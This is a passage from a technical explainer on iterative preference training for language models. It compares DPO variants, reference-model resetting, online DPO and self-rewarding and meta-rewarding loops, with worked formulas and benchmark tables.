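The gain in quality is less certain. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades.

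| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings. Seven beat DPO on Llama, and three beat it on Qwen. The best of 16 results will usually look good by chance. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge saw a reference answer and was told to consider how close each response came to it. This favors a method that keeps answers similar to the reference probable.

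Pipano and colleagues change the penalty in the original objective so that it is smallest when the policy matches the reference. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. If the chosen response becomes half as likely, its $\beta$ doubles, so a further fall in its probability increases the loss more. On the Reddit summaries, SquaredPO's win rate was 50.8% after one pass and 51.0% after four, while DPO's win rate collapsed.

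Some of that stability may come from SquaredPO stopping sooner. At the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.01, if the rejected response becomes 400 times less likely and the chosen one's probability stays the same, SquaredPO's margin is about 24, which leaves almost no gradient. DPO's margin is 0.06, so its gradient stays nearly at full strength. The drawback of stopping sooner is that SquaredPO barely improved on the starting model's summaries at any point.

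### Filtering the pairs

Pairs with a high CHES score cause most of the displacement, so another remedy is to remove them before training. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. DPO on this small set raised refusal rates. Training on the full dataset with an added NLL term also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the problem back.

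The length adjustment matters because inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive. A longer rejected response adds more of them to the sum, so the unadjusted score tends to flag pairs whose rejected response is longer. Filtering by that score would favor longer chosen responses and push the policy toward longer outputs.

Computing the score requires one pass of the model over the data, which takes little compute compared with generating the responses. The main drawback of filtering is the loss of training data. A loop that discarded 95% of its pairs would need twenty times as many prompts for the same amount of training, and would also lose the pairs that teach fine distinctions. Razin and colleagues tested filtering only on refusals, so its value for general instruction-following remains unknown. They suggest using the score to choose distinct pairs from a pool of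 candidates, which would suit a loop that already generates several responses per prompt.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, they split UltraFeedback by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three groups. Pairs with smaller gaps produced worse models. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to pairs with a clear gap and then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs. They report that it beats DPO on three benchmarks.

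They attribute the harm from close pairs to displacement, but responses with similar ratings don't necessarily have similar text. Close pairs are also more likely to be ranked in the wrong order, which could produce the same pattern. Imitation would help in that case too, because copying the slightly worse of two good responses does little harm.

### Giving each rejected token a replacement

DPO lowers the rejected response without specifying what should replace it. Xu and colleagues designed the Pairwise Cringe Loss to supply a replacement for each token. At every position in the rejected response, the method samples an alternative from the model's five most likely other tokens. If $s_t$ is the rejected token's score at position $t$ and $s_t^{*}$ is the alternative's, the penalty is

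$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = -\sum_t \log \frac{\exp(s_t^{*})}{\exp(s_t^{*}) + \exp(s_t)}.$$

With scores of 3 for the rejected token and 2 for the alternative, that position contributes 1.31. If training lowers the rejected token's score to 1, the contribution drops to 0.31. The full loss combines this penalty with imitation of the chosen response and multiplies both by a gate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sigma\left(\frac{b - M}{\kappa}\right)\left[-\log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}\right], \qquad M = \log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \log \pi(y^{-} \mid x).$$

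The gate shrinks toward 0 as the chosen response becomes more probable than the rejected one. The constant $b$ sets where this happens, and $\kappa$ sets how gradually. With $b = 0$ and $\kappa = 10$, log-probabilities of −50 for the chosen response and −55 for the rejected one give a gate of 0.38, while −52 and −75 give 0.09. The gate uses the policy's raw probabilities, so the loss needs no reference model. Xu and colleagues saw no sign that the policy degraded without one.

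This loss counters displacement by rewarding the chosen response directly, as an NLL term does, and by steering the probability taken from a rejected token toward a plausible substitute. The protection is incomplete, because training can also reduce the loss by closing the gate, which depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. The substitute may also be no better than the rejected token. If a solution contains a wrong number, the model's other likely candidates for that position may be wrong too. Xu and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.005 and 0.01, so the penalty has a small weight compared with imitation.

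The comparison of losses uses AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of 805 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rates below are against an older OpenAI model, averaged over three runs. The first row uses human preference pairs, and the second adds best-versus-worst pairs from the model's own responses.

| | DPO | Pairwise Cringe |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| With self-generated pairs | 53.6% | 54.7% |

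A lead of one or two points on 805 prompts could easily be due to chance. The experiment also measured win rates rather than probabilities, so it cannot show whether less displacement caused the lead. Other replacements for the DPO loss call for similar caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none was reliably better than the original once the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons.

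## Repeating the round

Each round gives the policy new weights. Before the next round, an engineer can also refresh the responses, the reference model, the prompts and the scorer.

| Part of the loop | If the engineer refreshes it | If the engineer keeps the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Pairs contain the policy's current mistakes | No generation cost, but the pairs drift away from what the policy writes |
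| Reference model | Each round can move as far as the one before | All rounds share one limit on distance from the starting model |
| Prompts | New questions, and less memorization | No need to find more, but fewer of them still yield useful pairs |
| Scorer | Scores stay accurate on the new responses | No new labels, but the scorer rates text unlike its training data |

Some methods refresh only part of the setup between rounds. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes sDPO, which splits a fixed dataset into parts and updates the reference model between them, and OPTune, which regenerates only selected responses.

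Most loops keep the same scorer every round, because a new reward model needs new labels. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, point out that a reward model trained on an older model's responses becomes less suitable as the policy's responses diverge from them. They prompt a language model to judge responses instead, so an engineer can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. When they told the judge to prefer shorter answers, the average response shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. If the policy judges its own responses, training it also changes the scorer every round, even if no one intends that.

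### Why old pairs lose value

A rejected response is useful only while the policy might still produce something like it. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers contain an invented statistic, and training against such answers cuts the share to 0.1%. Eliminating the rest would now change only one answer in a thousand. Meanwhile, rambling endings may have grown from 2% of answers to 10%, and the old training pairs contain few examples of them.

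DPO nevertheless keeps training on the old pairs, because their influence fades slowly at $\beta = 0.1$. The loss continues to push down responses that the policy has almost stopped generating. This has little direct effect on the output, but it can cause displacement.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches between the training data and the policy. The first exists from the start if a different model wrote the responses, and the second grows as training changes the policy. Sampling from the current policy at the start of each round removes both, but the second begins to grow again with the first update. A single pass over 20,000 pairs, at 128 pairs per update, makes about 156 updates before the policy generates new responses.

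### What happens when the reference moves

The derivation of DPO showed that the best policy after one round is the reference multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reward stays the same and each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. Then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\,e^{Tr/\beta}.$$

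The rescaling factors depend only on the prompt, so they combine into one constant. A single round from the starting model with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$ would give the same policy. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore act like one round at 0.033.

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with $\beta = 0.1$, each round with a new reference multiplies the odds of the better one by $e^{0.1/0.1} = e \approx 2.7$.

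| Rounds | Odds, reference reset each round | Probability of the better response | Odds, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 2.7 |

When the reference moves, each round's penalty covers only the distance from the previous policy, so nothing keeps the model close to its starting point. With enough rounds, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response, however unlikely it was originally. Keeping the total constraint at 0.1 over three rounds would require $\beta = 0.3$ in each.

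With a fixed reference, every round has the same best policy, so in theory the odds stay at 2.7. Later rounds can still help in practice, because training usually ends before the model reaches the best policy, and new samples provide evidence about responses that the earlier pairs missed.

The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum, that the pairs cover all the responses and that the reward never changes. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher would win only 52.5% of comparisons, and DPO would settle at a margin of 0.1. Iterative DPO breaks this assumption by always labeling the higher-scoring response as the winner, so even one round with a fixed reference would raise the winner's odds over the loser without limit if training continued. The learning rate and the number of updates then determine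 how far the policy moves, so the formula correctly predicts the direction of the drift but not its size.

Resetting the reference affects training with these hard labels too. Suppose earlier rounds have raised the log-odds of the better response by 18. A new pair of the same two responses has a margin of 1.8 and a weight of 0.14 if the reference is the original model, but a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5 if the reference is a fresh copy of the policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) argues similarly for updating the reference during training, because the DPO loss flattens as the margin grows. Its method, TR-DPO, either copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals or repeatedly mixes a fraction of the policy's weights into it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to use TR-DPO in the TRL library.

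Mixing slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Suppose each update moves the reference's log-odds halfway toward the policy's, and the policy then moves to 1 above the new reference. The reference still rises by 0.5 with each update, without limit.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a comparison in which an updated reference gave better results than a fixed one. But repeatedly resetting the reference weakens the constraint on the policy, even if $\beta$ stays the same. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds that the policy needs a weak constraint to learn to favor better outputs, but that a weak constraint also pushes the probabilities of certain tokens to extremes, which probably makes the model less stable.

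*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that training image generators failed when the reference model was updated every 32 steps. The reference drifted until it could no longer generate good images, and the model being trained then degenerated too. The paper addresses this by penalizing the reference's distance from the initial model. Thirty-two steps is much shorter than a typical round of Iterative DPO, and image generators may behave differently from language models, so the result doesn't show how many rounds a language model can go through before it degrades. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar risk for language models, in which updates continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor.

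### Evidence that fresh responses help

Xu and colleagues compared one and two training passes on AlpacaFarm. The second pass raised the win rate by 3.4 points for DPO and by 2.7 points for the Pairwise Cringe Loss. Two simpler versions of the Cringe Loss gained about 2 points each. When language models instead of people supplied the original preferences, the Pairwise Cringe Loss gained 3.9 points.

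These gains can't all come from updating the reference model, because the Pairwise Cringe Loss doesn't use one. But the second pass also had more data, with up to 20,000 new pairs added to the 10,000 human ones. A better control would have added the same number of pairs written by the original model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues ran such a control on grade-school mathematics, where a second round beat a first round with twice the data by about 3 points.

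Guo and colleagues refreshed the responses much more often. At every training step, the current policy, a PaLM 2-XS model, wrote two responses to each prompt in the batch, the much larger PaLM 2-L picked the better one, and a DPO update followed. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the method averaged the results to cancel position bias. The reference stayed fixed at the fine-tuned starting model, so any benefit did not come from updating it.

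On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset improved at first, but its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500. The online version overtook it after 4,000 steps and kept improving. Guo and colleagues then picked the best checkpoint of each version and had people compare the checkpoints' responses on three tasks.

| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
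|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Because the comparison used the best checkpoints, the late collapse of offline DPO can't explain the gap. Online training also beat offline training on the summaries with two other loss functions, winning 65% and 71% of comparisons and losing under 4%.

The labels are a more serious confound. Offline DPO learned from human preferences and online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's, so the experiment changed the judge as well as the age of the responses. A four-way comparison of summaries partly checks for this. Raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, reinforcement learning from human feedback 6% and reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3%. AI labels alone therefore don't guarantee good results, but the reinforcement learning methods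 differ from online DPO in other ways.

Online DPO still reduces each comparison to a winner and a loser. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have the judge score responses instead and use the scores to weight ordinary fine-tuning, so fresh responses don't need to come in pairs. They report that the scores agree with people more often than the judge's pairwise choices do, and that their method outperforms the one from Guo and colleagues.

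### When freshness matters most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when the age of the responses matters. They mainly varied how likely the starting model was to write high-reward responses.

The first experiments used an artificial problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward is known exactly. In one version, the starting policy rarely produced the highest-reward responses. In the other, those responses were close to what it already wrote. Sampling more often, in smaller batches, helped in both versions, but old samples did much less harm in the second.

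Next they trained language models on rewards that depended only on length. One reward favored the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote. Another favored responses near the dataset's average of 203 tokens. They trained with PPO, using 64 responses per update, and varied how many responses the policy wrote at a time. If it writes 256 at once, the fourth update uses responses from a policy that is three updates old.

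Even this small delay slowed learning when the goal was very short responses. The delay mattered more when Tajwar and colleagues also shortened most of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the starting model's output. When the goal was average length, the delay made almost no difference. On AlpacaFarm, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and two other training methods, older responses again led to lower rewards.

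Repeating the round can make rare good responses common enough to sample. If a good kind of answer has probability 0.1%, a set of eight samples includes it about 0.8% of the time. If one round of training on related answers raises its probability to 2%, eight new samples include it about 15% of the time, and when they do, the next round can reinforce it directly. Sets of eight drawn from the original model would still include it only 0.8% of the time.

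Responses can sometimes be reused without harm. In one experiment, a method that imitates the best of several samples learned more from two updates on each sample than from one, though too many updates hurt. PPO did about as well with eight updates as with one, probably because it filters out responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. DPO has no such filter, so continuing to train on one set of pairs is riskier.

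Tajwar and colleagues also studied what they call the negative gradient, meaning any update that directly lowers a response's probability, which DPO has but ReST lacks. They found that, like fresh sampling, it helps most when good responses are unlikely at first, and that the two benefits complement each other. Imitation pushes up the probability of all the good responses in the data. Methods with fresh samples or a negative gradient move probability faster onto a subset of them, which can make responses less varied. Iterative DPO combines both, so it is best suited to tasks where the starting model can give a good answer but rarely does.

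The freshest possible samples may not be the best ones to train on. In *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) generate the rejected responses with a model whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. They store the responses in a buffer that replaces its oldest entries first, and train on pairs drawn at random from it. In their experiments, this worked better than using responses from the current policy. They suggest that the averaging smooths out erratic changes and that the pairs in the buffer gradually get harder.

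Their chosen responses come from an existing dataset, though, so they never go out of date as a policy's own best samples do. The averaged model makes each rejected response by rewriting one segment of the chosen one. The result shows that slightly old rejected responses can be useful, but not that a loop could run for long without new ones.

### Why the gains flatten

Improvement usually slows after the first round or two, as it did for Pang, Yuan and colleagues on every benchmark. Some slowing would occur even if every round worked perfectly, because the policy has less left to gain as it approaches the best response it can write. In the example with two responses, each reset multiplies the better response's odds by the same factor, but its probability rises by 23 percentage points in the first round, 15 in the second and 7 in the third, and would rise by only 3 in a fourth.

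The supply of useful pairs also shrinks. In the same example, two samples differ 50% of the time at the start but only 9% after three rounds. Questions with known answers also yield fewer pairs in later rounds, as Pang, Yuan and colleagues found on ARC-Challenge. A reward model can usually still rank similar responses, but the differences in quality become smaller relative to its errors. New prompts ease the shortage unless they are also easy for the policy.

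Easy pairs are another cause. If the rejected response has an obvious flaw, the policy soon learns to tell it apart from the chosen one, and the gradient weakens before the policy has learned much else. This is a particular problem for SPIN, which always uses a reference answer as the chosen response and the policy's own answer as the rejected one.

Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, examined why SPIN stops improving. After the first iteration, successive models' responses had almost identical log-probability distributions, so each round trained on nearly the same material as the last. The labels were also unreliable. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the policy's responses as at least as good as the human-written ones, but SPIN labelled all of them as rejected.

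A method called DNPO makes two changes. First, GPT-4o-mini scores both responses from 0 to 100, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. Second, DNPO adds random noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected response. A small trainable layer sets the size of the noise. This layer is trained to reduce the margin between the two responses, while the policy is trained to increase it.

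Yang, Le and colleagues say the noise is necessary because the chosen and rejected responses start with a large margin, which leaves little gradient. That doesn't fit their loss. The reference is a copy of the policy, so without noise every pair starts with a margin of 0. More likely, the margin grows quickly once training begins. The noise can still strengthen the update. If the noise lowers the reference's log-probability for the rejected response by 10, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the margin starts at −1 and the weight at 0.73 instead of 0.5.

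They compared the two methods using average accuracy on six benchmarks, after a shared first iteration of SPIN.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 51.4% | 58.7% |
| SPIN, final iteration | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| DNPO, final iteration | 52.8% | 61.2% |

DNPO improved in every iteration on the smaller model, while SPIN peaked early and then declined. The noise and the new labels each helped when tested alone. The noise contributed most in the iteration after the shared start, and the new labels in the one after that.

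The gains are small, and DNPO had help from a stronger model that SPIN didn't use. That model's judgment is also open to question. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought garment. In the human-written response, the writer says they can't buy clothes, while the policy's response is a made-up review of a blouse. Yang, Le and colleagues present the made-up review as the better response.

The relabeling adds nothing new to a loop that already scores its samples, because best-versus-worst pairing never assumes that a particular source is better. The noise might still help, but they didn't test it on pairs where the policy wrote both responses.

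### Seeking the same gains without the rounds

Each round requires generating and scoring a new set of responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ask how much of the benefit comes from using a separate preference model to score the responses, which ordinary DPO does not do.

They built a controlled test from a public set of dialogues, labeling all the pairs with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for true human preferences. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on these pairs with ordinary DPO. For Iterative DPO, they first trained a preference model on the same pairs, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy. They then ran three rounds, each using a different third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt.

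Iterative DPO won even though it had no additional labels. The preference model can't contain more information about the true preferences than the pairs it learned from, so its advantage must come from how it uses those pairs. The preference model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than the DPO-trained policy did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of a group of responses.

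Zhang and colleagues trace this to how each model turns text into a preference. A preference model adds a single linear layer that outputs one number, while DPO expresses preferences through the probabilities of every token in the response. This makes DPO more flexible and more prone to memorizing errors. When they flipped labels at random, only the DPO-style model could memorize all the flipped labels.

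Their alternative, DP3O, trains the preference model and then uses its probabilities as soft labels for the original pairs. If the model gives the chosen response a probability $\hat{p}$ of being better, the training target is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{p},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\hat{p} = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.85, which corresponds to a margin of 1.73. The loss for that pair therefore has a finite minimum, unlike the loss with a hard label. The method generates no new responses.

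The table gives average win rates against the starting model's responses and the preferred responses in the dataset. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the training labels.

| | True labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 44.2% | 12.8% |
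| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With true labels, DP3O took 1.55 hours to train and Iterative DPO took 2.67. Iterative DPO finished nearly 5 points ahead and was still improving, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable in performance. DP3O closed about half of the gap between ordinary and Iterative DPO. Iterative DPO's fresh responses are the obvious explanation for the other half, although the methods also differ in their use of soft and hard labels. In a larger experiment with Mistral-7B, DP3O roughly matched Iterative DPO in about half the time.

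The results with flipped labels show that whether repeating the round helps depends on how accurate the preference model is. With 30% of labels flipped, the preference model was accurate enough for every round to help. With 45% flipped, every round made the policy worse, and by the third it won 17% of comparisons with its starting point. All three rounds used the same preference model, so they repeated its mistakes. The formula for repeated resets predicts this pattern, because the factor $e^{Tr/\beta}$ amplifies errors in the reward just as it amplifies real differences in quality.

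## When the model judges its own responses

Unlike a fixed scorer, a policy that scores its own responses could improve its judgment along with its writing. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by replacing the reward model in Xu and colleagues' loop with the policy itself.

### The original experiment

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a model without any chat training, and fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of responses that people wrote and ranked. The 3,200 instruction examples taught the model to answer requests, and the 1,630 evaluation examples taught it to judge answers. Each evaluation example ends with a short justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has rankings but no justifications, so they had a model fine-tuned on the instruction examples alone write them, and kept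 the judgments whose scores agreed with the human rankings.

The judging prompt tells the model to score each response by adding up to five points, one at a time. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the request, and a third for answering the request's basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, direct and well organized, and a fifth for expert content with nothing superfluous.

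1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts modeled on the seed examples.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy judges every response three times, and the average is the response's score.
4. The best and worst responses form a pair for DPO, unless their scores tie.

This produced 3,964 preference pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second. The first of the paper's three iterations was supervised training on the seed examples, so only the other two used preference pairs.

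| | After seed training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with human rankings as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

GPT-4 also compared successive models directly on 256 prompts. It rated the round 1 model better than its predecessor on 55.5% of them and worse on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The round 2 model beat the round 1 model by 47.7% to 12.5%.

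These are large gains from fewer than 5,000 human-derived examples, but the win rates are not corrected for length. Responses more than doubled in length, and judges tend to prefer longer ones, so an unknown part of the gain probably comes from verbosity. The human evaluation was also limited, because the authors themselves compared responses to only 50 prompts. Without knowing which model wrote which response, they found a growing advantage over the baseline, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. The win rate on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic questions did not improve, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Yuan and colleagues call the results preliminary because they ran the loop in a single setting with one starting model.

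### Where the judging skill came from

According to the paper, the model became a better judge as it became a better writer. Before it saw any evaluation examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Training on those examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of preference training added only 3 points. The test set probably contains about 500 pairs, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Rank correlation with people also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35, so there was probably some real improvement. But people wrote the test responses, so the experiment did not measure how well the model judges its own responses, which is what the loop requires.

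The wording of the judging prompt affected agreement with people far more than the loop did. An earlier prompt also used a five-point scale but described each score as a separate category, like the options in a multiple-choice question. With that prompt, the model trained only on instruction examples agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% with the additive prompt. Tied scores may partly explain why agreement was below 50%, but the model's rank correlation with people was also negative, at −0.18, so a loop that used this judge would have tended to train the model toward responses people ranked lower.

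Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the evaluation examples. The judge sometimes ignored the scoring format, and otherwise it usually gave a 4. So many responses tied that the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The policy still improved on the baseline, but much less than in the main experiment. The evaluation examples therefore helped by making the judge more accurate and by making it use more of the scale, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

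Another variant dropped the rejected responses and used ordinary supervised training on the seed examples plus 11,254 responses with a perfect score. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, and no other configuration tested helped. Imitating unselected samples from a model only reproduces that model, so all the learning must come from the selection. A judge that often gives full marks filters out little, whereas a pair of best and worst responses still gives the model a contrast to learn from. ReST did improve models by imitation alone, but it used a separate reward model and raised the selection threshold at each step.

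### How a model can learn from its own verdicts

A model may be able to correct its own mistakes because judging a response can be easier than writing one. Finding a whole number whose cube is 4,913 takes some search, while checking that 17 works takes two multiplications. Similarly, a model may write an answer that ignores half of a request and still detect the omission when prompted to check whether the answer is complete.

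Learning is possible even without such an advantage, because responses vary in quality and the loop selects among them. Suppose that quality and the error of a single judgment both have a standard deviation of 1, and that errors are independent. With $k$ judgments per response, the best-scoring of four responses has an expected quality of

$$\frac{1.03}{\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}$$

standard deviations above the policy's average. This is 0.73 with one judgment, 0.89 with three and 0.99 with eleven. The policy could not reliably write a response that good on its first attempt, so training on the selection can raise its average.

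A poor judge can also improve the policy if its errors are random. Every pair has the same weight at the start of a round, so a reversed label exactly reverses the pair's contribution to the update. If the judge orders a fraction $p$ of pairs correctly, the average update is $2p - 1$ times what perfect labels would give. A judge that is right 60% of the time therefore gives an average update in the right direction, at a fifth of the full size. With thousands of pairs, most of the noise averages out.

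As with majority votes, none of this helps with shared errors. If a model has learned a false date, it will write that date and judge it correct all three times.

### Can self-judging add information?

A common objection is that a closed loop has nowhere to get new information from. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, trace it to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the facts $S$ about the world affect the new policy $\pi_1$ only through the old one $\pi_0$, then

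$$I(S;\pi_1) \le I(S;\pi_0),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of self-training can teach a model a phone number that its weights do not determine.

The theorem is correct, but it limits only the information in the weights, not how well the model uses that information. Huang and colleagues argue that self-training reduces the computation needed to reach knowledge the model already has. Suppose a model's first word is "A" with probability 0.6 and "B" with probability 0.4. After "A", three continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has probability 0.2. After "B", one continuation has probability 0.9, so that response has probability 0.36. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to "A" and misses the most likely response, even though the model's own probabilities identify it. Computing the probability of a given response is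 easy, but finding the most likely response is computationally intractable in the worst case.

They study a simple self-score, the log-probability of the response under the model, and call the resulting process sharpening. Its effect follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the reward is $\log \pi_0$ and the reference is also $\pi_0$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1+1/\beta}$. When each new policy becomes both the scorer and the reference, the exponents multiply:

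$$\pi_T \propto \pi_0^{\,(1+1/\beta)^T}.$$

With a fixed reward, the exponent grows by the same amount each round, but here it grows geometrically. The table shows what happens to three possible responses when $\beta = 1$.

| Rounds | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

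If X is the correct answer, accuracy rises from 50% to 98% without any outside information. If Y is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to under 2%. Both outcomes are consistent with the data-processing inequality, so whether self-judging helps depends on how well the model's own score tracks quality, which is an empirical question.

Huang and colleagues found mostly favorable evidence when they tested seven models on six tasks, drawing up to 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each position. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, correct solutions to MATH problems had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Training some of the models on the selected responses also improved them. The controlled test by Zhang, Zhou and Cai also fits this account because a preference model with no additional labels still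 improved their policy.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to several rounds with the same log-probability score. They measure the starting model by

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's likeliest response to prompt $x$. If that response has probability 0.01 on every prompt, $\kappa_0$ is 100. They prove that in the worst case, a single round with $n$ samples fails at a rate of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. Over several rounds, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially, which they offer as the reason why self-rewarding works.

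That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem counts a round as a failure on a prompt if the new policy gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less, so the policy in the table would count as a success after one round whether X was right or wrong. For open-ended writing, a policy that puts over half its probability on one exact text would not be desirable. The theory explains how a self-judging loop becomes confident and consistent, but it assumes the link between confidence and quality. It also doesn't cover written verdicts, which Yuan and colleagues used.

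Few published loops are closed to outside information. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to judge responses from human rankings, and another model wrote the prompts. They also chose when to stop training by having Anthropic's Claude 2 compare the responses of successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts. This adds very little information, but it guards against the decline that often follows too much DPO. Their results therefore show that a little outside information can help a lot, and are weaker evidence about a loop that has none. The model's lack of progress in mathematics also fits the objection. Yuan and colleagues take it as a sign that their training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

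### Training the judge as well

In the original loop, each preference pair consists of two responses, so the model's judging can improve only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds pairs of judgments to the training data. The same model writes responses, judges them, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its judgments.

For each prompt, the policy writes seven responses and judges each one eleven times. The average scores, adjusted to favor shorter responses, determine the pairs of responses. Forming pairs of judgments takes three more steps.

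1. The method picks the response whose eleven scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it.
2. The model compares the judgments of that response two at a time, in both orders.
3. A statistical fit turns the results into a rating for each judgment, much as chess ratings summarize games. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments form a pair for DPO.

The procedure uses a lot of compute. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so a single prompt can require 110 comparisons on top of the 77 judgments.

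Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it on the evaluation examples from the original experiment. They then ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, training the judge only in the first two. For comparison, they also ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same preference for shorter responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
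|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| After the evaluation examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

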